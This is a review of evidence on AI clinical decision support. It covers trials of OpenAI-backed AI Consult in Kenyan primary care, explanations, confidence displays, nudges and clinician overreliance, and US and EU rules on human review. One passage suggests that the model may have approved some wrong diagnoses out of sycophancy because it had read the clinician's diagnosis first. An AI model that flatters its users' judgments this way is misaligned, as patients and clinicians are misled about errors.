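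| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11 | 16.7% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 28 | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18 | 6.4%, not significant |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 14 | 4.3%, not significant |

Judging from the published figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after the first month to the coaching. But Penda was also fixing the software during that month, and clinicians were gaining practice, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

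Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% in the group that didn't. Clinicians still saw many red alerts, even though the system was designed to interrupt rarely.

Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. The model had read the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, so sycophancy may have led it to approve some wrong ones. A green tick also gives the clinician no reasoning to question. Some of the 20.5% may not have been missed errors, because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as one.

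Physicians rated the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be because a language model had already helped shape the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

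Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% gave no answer. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

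### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Fewer than 1% were lost to follow-up, a much smaller share than in the previous study.

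The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

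The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. Suppose treatment fails for 3% of AI patients and 4% of controls at one clinic, and for 1% and 1.3% at another. AI patients do better at both, but if three quarters of them attend the first clinic and three quarters of the controls attend the second, the overall failure rates are 2.5% with AI and 2.0% without.

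Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the rate would be a large effect for any advice system. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Under the same planning assumptions, reliably detecting a fall of five per 1,000 would take about 32,000 patients. They also attribute the lack of precision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's 2.0% matched the plan's assumption.

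The trial was even less able to detect differences in the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

The two groups may also have been more alike than they appeared. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult already. If they had learned from it how to avoid errors, they would have applied that knowledge during the trial.

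Even a large reduction in diagnostic errors might have little effect on the rate of treatment failure. The 2025 reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many illnesses in primary care clear up even when the diagnosis is wrong, and the harm from a missed chronic disease may take years to appear.

Written records were rated higher with AI Consult in a review of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the better ratings may partly reflect the model's writing. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in more specific measures of care, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure,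 though some of the groups compared were small.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Sepsis alerts are usually wrong, but red alerts are right much more often, partly because the problems they are meant to catch are so common in these clinics.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% (232 of 1,000). The reviewers judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, so clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. Because most of the advice was sound, the usual fault was probably that they did too little of what it recommended. The sample contained only 42 bad alerts, which makes it harder to say whether clinicians can recognise one.

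Each alert came with a reason, but neither study compared alerts with and without reasons. The improvements can therefore be attributed only to the whole package of automatic checks, colours, reasons and suggested actions, plus coaching in the 2025 study.

### The time that explanations take

Saving time is one of the main things clinicians want from AI. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, an interview study in ophthalmology, participants expected efficiency, easier work and better care. An explanation that slows clinicians down weakens one of their main reasons for using the tool. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) investigates this problem among ophthalmologists.

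Explanations can slow clinicians down or speed them up, depending on the explanation and the task. Written explanations added about seven seconds per chest X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, which would come to about 11 minutes over 100 images. But in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists screening photographs for diabetic eye disease worked significantly faster with the AI's answer and explanation than with the answer alone or with no AI. The explanations added little to their overall accuracy, although their accuracy on mild disease was significantly higher with explanations.

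Clinicians may decide quickly because the explanation led them straight to the evidence, or because they accepted the AI's answer without checking it. Measuring time separately for correct and incorrect AI answers would help distinguish these cases, since a clinician who is checking properly should slow down when the AI is wrong.

In the 2025 study of AI Consult, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Most of the extra time seems to have gone into responding to alerts, and the gap was widest in visits where the model ran many times. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

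### Explanations and familiarity

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care and showed them alerts from a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will get worse. Each alert came with two lists of reasons, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the top reason on the first list matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but no reason on the second list did.

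The disagreement did not trouble most participants as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they valued accurate predictions over accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" because it was the staff's job to find out what was happening to the patient.

That attitude is sensible at the bedside. Twelve participants said that an alert should prompt them to review the patient, which gives them better evidence than a list of factors. A radiologist reading a scan usually has no patient to examine, so she may depend more on the explanation. Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, so their interviews cannot show how staff would react to a false alarm with poor reasons. Clinicians who are willing to overlook an irrelevant explanation when an alert is right may also overlook one when the alert is wrong.

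Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and less as they gain experience with it. This fits what participants said about building trust through repeated use. But none of the 14 participants had used an AI decision tool. Eleven had used only decision tools without AI, and three had used no computer-based decision tools. The finding is therefore a prediction about how trust would develop.

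If the prediction is right, it is a problem for using explanations to catch errors. A clinician who has seen a tool succeed 200 times has good evidence about its average accuracy, but none about whether it is wrong for the patient in front of her. Her experience may also mislead her, because she sees every false alarm but may never learn about a patient whose disease the tool missed and another team later diagnosed. If the hospital buys a new scanner or the vendor updates the model, the accuracy she learned to trust may no longer apply.

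Suppose that after a few months a clinician opens the AI's explanation in one case out of ten, and no more often when the AI is wrong. Explanations can then help her catch at most a tenth of its errors, however clear they are. She could catch more by opening them when an answer surprises her, which is how Rahman and colleagues expect senior clinicians to use them. In those cases she already doubts the AI, and the explanation may help her settle the disagreement. But she will not open it when she and the AI have made the same mistake.

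## Measures other than explanations that prompt clinicians to check

If a clinician opens an explanation only when an answer surprises her, she needs another way to know which unsurprising answers to check. A tool can show how confident the model is, supply evidence she can judge for herself, or make her think before she accepts its answer. A hospital can also train her or change who is responsible for the decision. Most of these measures take time, and some make her reject correct advice.

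### Confidence and abstention

A confidence score helps a clinician decide when to look more closely. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A tool can also abstain, withholding its answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. The clinician then reads the case alone and has no wrong answer to copy.

Suppose an AI would be right on 900 of 1,000 scans, but it withholds its answer on the 100 scans where its confidence is below 70%. Half of those 100 answers would have been wrong. When a clinician sees a wrong answer, she gets 40% of cases right, compared with 70% alone. When she sees a correct answer, she gets 90% right, compared with 80% alone. Withholding the 100 answers therefore gains her 15 correct diagnoses where the AI was wrong and loses her five where it was right.

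The AI's other 50 errors are above the threshold, so the clinician sees them with a confidence score of at least 70%, which may discourage her from checking. Raising the threshold would withhold more of these errors but also more correct answers. If the next 300 cases above the threshold contain 30 errors, withholding those answers too would gain nine correct diagnoses and lose 27. With these numbers, abstention helps only where the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

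Better calibration would not remove confident errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in about five of every 100 answers it gives with 95% confidence. Shortcuts make the problem worse, because a model that has learned to associate a hospital tag with disease may be most confident when the tag is present. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the model's confidence only modestly predicted which flags were correct.

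*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet), found that examiners who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice were less confident than usual. The AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases. A confidence display might have warned the examiners, but the study did not test one.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested a confidence display with 30 pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The pharmacists were checking pills, not diagnosing patients, but the study reports results for right and wrong advice separately. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures and accepted or rejected the contents, 100 times with AI and 100 times without. Half of them saw only whether the pill's features matched,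 while the other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind the AI's answer.

| AI's advice | Checks per pharmacist | Correct with AI's answer only | Correct with answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, correctly | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject, wrongly | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept, correctly | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept, wrongly | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence histogram protects patients from receiving the wrong drug when the AI wrongly approves it. That result comes from only 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists got 25 right with the histogram and 23 right without it.

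The first two rows are more encouraging. When the AI recommended rejecting a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram followed the recommendation more often if it was right and overrode it more often if it was wrong. When the AI recommended accepting a bottle, they rejected more bottles, including many that were correctly filled.

Across all checks, participants overrode wrong advice more often with the histogram (85.9%) than without it (80.7%), but they also accepted correct advice less often (94.6% versus 97.2%). Overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower with the histogram (93.1%) than without it (94.2%). The researchers had selected images to make errors more common than they are with the real model, which is right 98.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the histogram would lead people to reject correct advice far more often than it would help them catch an error. A pharmacy might still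 accept this trade-off, since rechecking a correct bottle does much less harm than dispensing the wrong drug.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram decided faster in all four situations. But each group had only 15 people, and those who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average, so some of the differences may be due to who was in each group.

### Evidence the clinician can check

Evidence about a disease can help a clinician recognise an error even if she knows nothing about how the model works. For example, if she can see that two X-rays look alike, the comparison does not have to reflect how the model reached its output.

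Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) based a tool on this idea in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. When the AI gives a diagnosis, the screen also shows four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. The first "factor" is the AI finding the right examples, and the second is the clinician matching them to her patient's X-ray. If the AI's diagnosis is a collapsed lung and the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the four examples, she has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

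The researchers tested the tool with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, choosing from 14 options. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's answer | 64% | 27% |
| Answer and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Answer and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

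The examples raised physicians' accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was right but didn't raise it when the AI was wrong. The five-point gain could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because their accuracy was about the same as without AI. But physicians got only 24% of those cases right without AI, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

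The design may also have limited which errors physicians could catch, because all four examples showed the diagnosis the AI had chosen. If the AI chose a collapsed lung, a physician who was unsure between that and fluid around the lung saw no confirmed example of fluid. Showing examples of both diagnoses would better test whether comparison exposes errors.

Checking also has to be easy enough to be worth doing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Comparing an X-ray with four others may take a radiologist nearly as long as making the diagnosis.

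An explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could click to open the documents behind each verdict. Most said the documents were the most useful information they had, but participants used them less when they were also shown a written explanation. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents. If clinicians behave the same way, those most likely to accept a wrong answer will be the least likely to open the documents that contradict it.

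### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. One example is the human-first order, in which the tool hides its advice until the clinician has recorded a judgment. The tool can also hide its advice until the clinician asks for it. Medicine used such steps before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in which a doctor has to consider another diagnosis.

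*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs that force people to think about an AI's advice with two ordinary displays of explanations, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did. They helped most among people who like mental effort (those high in "need for cognition").

The participants disliked it, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective designs were often the most frustrating. A researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more tolerant of such designs. They may tolerate them for a difficult biopsy, but are less likely to for the fortieth routine X-ray of the day.

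The benefit does not always carry over to other tasks. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Another weakness of letting people decide when to see the advice is that they ask for it when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to reject it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. People who asked for the AI's advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. Those who did not ask avoided some of its errors but also missed some of its correct answers, so overall accuracy did not change.

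### Nudges for physicians using a language model

A nudge changes how a tool presents its advice without requiring the clinician to do anything. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two nudges used together, in 72 physicians who had all had training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

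The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, followed by a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- **Red:** below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
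- **Orange:** above its usual accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% would average 75% and produce a red light.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole diagnosis, including the evidence for and against it and the next steps. The group with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

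This is promising, but the preprint's abstract does not give separate results for sound and flawed recommendations. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But the same average could arise if an orange or green light encouraged them to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The trial also tested the nudges together, so it cannot show whether the accuracy figure would have had any effect without the lights.

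The lights may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, and a language model may detect an error inserted into a good answer more easily than one it would make itself. If all three models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. A physician who accepts green answers and rejects red ones is also relying on three models instead of one, without checking anything herself.

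### Who is responsible for the decision

Whether clinicians override an AI's answer when they doubt it may depend on who would be blamed for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. One group was told that the clinician bore full responsibility. A second shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The third, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The control group had no responsibility arrangement.

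Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. They gave their own diagnosis first and then saw an answer and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise theirs.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
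| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu suggest that reminding physicians at the moment of disagreement makes them check the AI's advice more carefully.

The trial does not report how often GPT-5.2 was right or give separate results for its correct and incorrect advice, so the improvement may have come from physicians accepting more good advice. The secondary results suggest this, because the dynamic group agreed with the AI more often and revised more diagnoses than the control group did.

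The equal-responsibility group's results are harder to explain. This group also agreed with the AI and revised its answers more often than the control group, but its estimated accuracy was nearly ten points lower. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, as one would expect on exam questions, switching to its answers should have raised accuracy. Either the AI was wrong surprisingly often or the two groups revised very different cases. Each group had only 24 people, so the results need to be replicated before hospitals change their rules on responsibility.

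The confidence result is also less useful than it looks. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence and correctness for each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To average 0.040 with 28% of answers wrong, the dynamic group would have needed almost no confidence in its wrong answers and almost complete confidence in its right ones. The figures look more like the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. A doctor's average confidence can match her average accuracy even if she doesn't know which of her diagnoses are wrong.

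Liu and Wu recorded their plan publicly before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, so the journal advises caution. Reminders could not help with mistakes the physician and the AI shared, because the program moved on to the next case whenever they agreed.

### Letting clinicians question the model

An interactive display lets a clinician explore a prediction instead of reading a fixed explanation of it. In principle, she might find a fault by changing an input and seeing an implausible result.

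*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested two versions of a sepsis tool. The "explanatory" version listed the most important factors with a clinical interpretation, while the "exploratory" version let users query the model in several ways. The 17 participants, mostly physicians, nurses and paramedics, assessed three patients with each version, and the AI was wrong about one of the three.

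Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.5% with the fixed version and 74.5% with the interactive one. With both versions, accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. But 65% of participants were appropriately sceptical of the wrong prediction with the fixed version, compared with 47% with the interactive one.

The difference was entirely among people with less intensive-care experience, whose rate of resisting the wrong advice fell from 50% to 20%. Those with more experience resisted it 86% of the time with either version. These percentages imply ten less experienced participants and seven more experienced ones, so the fall was from five people to two. A difference of three people is too small to show that interactive displays make novices less sceptical, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

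The result is still a reason to doubt that interaction leads to better checking. Participants took longer with the interactive version, found it more demanding and became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate. Someone who has spent several minutes exploring a prediction may feel she has checked it, even if she asked nothing that could have exposed the error. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple default display with optional interactive features.

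### Training

Training could help clinicians recognise errors by teaching them how models fail, and it could make them more willing to look for errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training. That work concerns average performance, which can improve without physicians catching more errors, because they learn to write better prompts or accept more good advice.

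There is less evidence that training helps clinicians reject bad advice. The 44 physicians in the planted-error trial described earlier had completed a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed suggestions. Participants in Qazi and colleagues' trial needed at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and the nudges still improved their scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so the courses may have reduced the problem by an unknown amount.

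Simple warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The diseases and images were invented, which kept prior knowledge from affecting the results but also meant participants had no relevant expertise to use.

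Researchers sometimes recommend AI training for clinicians based on evidence about medical training, which is a different safeguard. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to review children's records with and without a tool that underlines possible signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had finished. The published totals imply that these figures represent zero of four decisions and four of six. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training to reduce overreliance, but nobody in the study had received any.

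*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, also found much less automation bias among residents at the higher of two training levels, but cautions that the sample was small. That training takes several years of residency, so a hospital cannot reproduce it in a short course on AI.

Practice with a tool also may not teach clinicians when to distrust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, even in a simplified task where they saw the patients' outcomes.

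### Better judgment or less agreement

Making clinicians more suspicious of AI is useful only if they were accepting too much of its advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives an example in which they were not. Dermatologists took the AI's advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own diagnosis in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. A measure that made them reject all of the AI's advice would have prevented at most 82 errors and lost all 139 corrections.

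Only some of the clinical studies above that tested a measure against a comparison display or group reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

| Measure and comparison | When AI was right | When AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence histogram, compared with AI's answer alone | Accepted 2.6 points less | Overrode 5.2 points more | 1.1 points less accurate |
| Confirmed examples, compared with AI's answer alone | 5 points more accurate | No change | About 3 points more accurate |
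| Interactive display, compared with fixed explanation | No separate comparison | Appropriate scepticism 18 points lower | 2 points more accurate |
| Nudges, compared with recommendations alone | Not reported | Not reported | Score 7.6 points higher |
| Dynamic responsibility, compared with control | Not reported | Not reported | 12.5 points more accurate |

Of these measures, only the confidence histogram showed any sign of helping clinicians judge when to override the AI, and much of its effect was to make them more cautious in general. It seems to have improved their judgment only when the AI recommended rejecting a bottle. Forcing steps, such as requiring clinicians to answer before they see the AI's answer, have the best evidence outside medicine. But veterinary radiologists who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

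Nudges and dynamic responsibility, the two measures with the largest overall gains, may have helped clinicians override flawed recommendations, but we can't tell from the published results. Each physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial judged three sound recommendations and three flawed ones, so the team could find out without another trial by analysing the flawed ones separately.

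## What regulators require of explanations and human review

Most of these measures are optional for hospitals, but regulators also set conditions. In the United States, a decision-support tool can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, makers of AI medical devices will have to design them so that people can oversee them.

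### The US exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this version on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

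1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. Its maker intends her to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

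The first criterion rules out every tool that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin, however well it explains its output. The FDA therefore treats a melanoma classifier as a device whether or not it provides a heat map.

| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities in an image and grades them | Device | Analyses an image |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's own findings | Device rules not enforced | Gives one recommendation for the professional to review |
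| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Device rules not enforced | Leaves time for review |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device | Supports an urgent decision |
| Detects possible sepsis and sounds an alert | Device | Supports an urgent decision |

Makers of image tools have to follow device rules instead. For software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, federal regulations (21 CFR 892.2070) require labelling that describes the intended patients and users, when the software may fail, and performance test results. The regulations do not require a reason for each answer, but they do require the maker to show that the software improves readers' performance. That is closer to what matters for patients, though an average improvement can hide overreliance.

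### What counts as a basis for review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including the data they used and the results of validation studies;
- relevant details about the patient at hand, and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

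The first three items are the same for every patient. A clinician might learn from them that nobody tested the software on pregnant women. That is a good reason for caution with a pregnant patient, but it doesn't show whether the recommendation for her is wrong. The last item can expose some individual errors, such as a recommendation made without a lab result that was missing. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example how the patient's details matched a guideline's criteria.

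In one FDA example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarized its performance for users. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot see exactly which information it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

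A list of feature scores would presumably fill that last gap, but the FDA does not ask developers to show that such a list is faithful to the model. Explanations adjusted to look medically sensible, like those in He and colleagues' insulin study, could make a clinician's review easier while hiding a fault.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not flag it. The fourth criterion does little to prevent such misses, because software that overlooks a disease may produce no recommendation that a clinician could review.

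The FDA says urgency makes automation bias worse because people have less time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, whatever the software shows the clinician. This limit is sensible, but the FDA has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Routine work can also leave little time for review.

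The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion. The FDA has now moved that limit to the fourth. Covington sees no real change in the FDA's approach, while Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes somewhat more flexibility. The FDA also broadened the patient information that exempt software can use. It previously included only what clinicians commonly discuss, but now also accepts other relevant information supported by well-understood sources, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

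A more important change for diagnosis concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still considers such software a device but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab values may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A language-model assistant that uses the same information could fit this description.

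Software that leaves out alternatives it rates as improbable may omit the correct diagnosis when it is confident in a wrong one. But in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the model gave them a ranked list than when it gave one diagnosis. The FDA's older preference for several options has little experimental support, at least as a protection against overreliance.

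### Disclosure in US health records

Another federal rule required vendors of federally certified electronic health record systems to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supplied from January 2025, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes" included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, its performance, and the plan for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users could see them directly on the screen or through a link. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted clinicians to be able to assess whether an algorithm was valid, effective and safe, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

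The department's health-technology office, ONC, has now dropped the disclosure requirement and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. Both end on 28 December under its new rule, HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC acted partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC blamed the compliance burden for discouraging investment and considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

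In January, the FDA recommended that developers give clinicians information about a tool's purpose, data and validation so that they could review its advice independently. In October, ONC, which is part of the same department, stopped requiring much the same information, partly on the grounds that clinicians were not reading it. If ONC is right, clinicians may seldom carry out the review on which the FDA's fourth criterion depends.

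ONC's evidence came from developers, who bore the cost of disclosure, but it is plausible that few doctors open such pages during a shift. Critics of the new rule mostly accept this but object that other people need the information. Nonalgorithmic argues that hospital governance, procurement and safety teams could use it to question a vendor before buying a tool and to check the tool's performance later. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

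Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Hospital and clinician groups objected that this makes them responsible for vetting AI, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Hospitals may not get lower prices in return, because ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than pass them on, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

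Nonalgorithmic claims that nondiscrimination law is now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA review. This slightly overstates the change, because a tool is still exempt from device law only if it lets clinicians review the basis for its advice. But makers don't need FDA approval before selling exempt tools, so they largely judge for themselves whether they meet that condition.

### Information and oversight under the EU AI Act

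The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Diagnostic software generally meets this definition. Makers of high-risk systems must meet several requirements, two of which directly concern explanations.

Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that "deployers", the organisations that use it, such as hospitals, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain an output. The article does not require a heat map or any other specific type of explanation.

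Article 14 concerns human oversight. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
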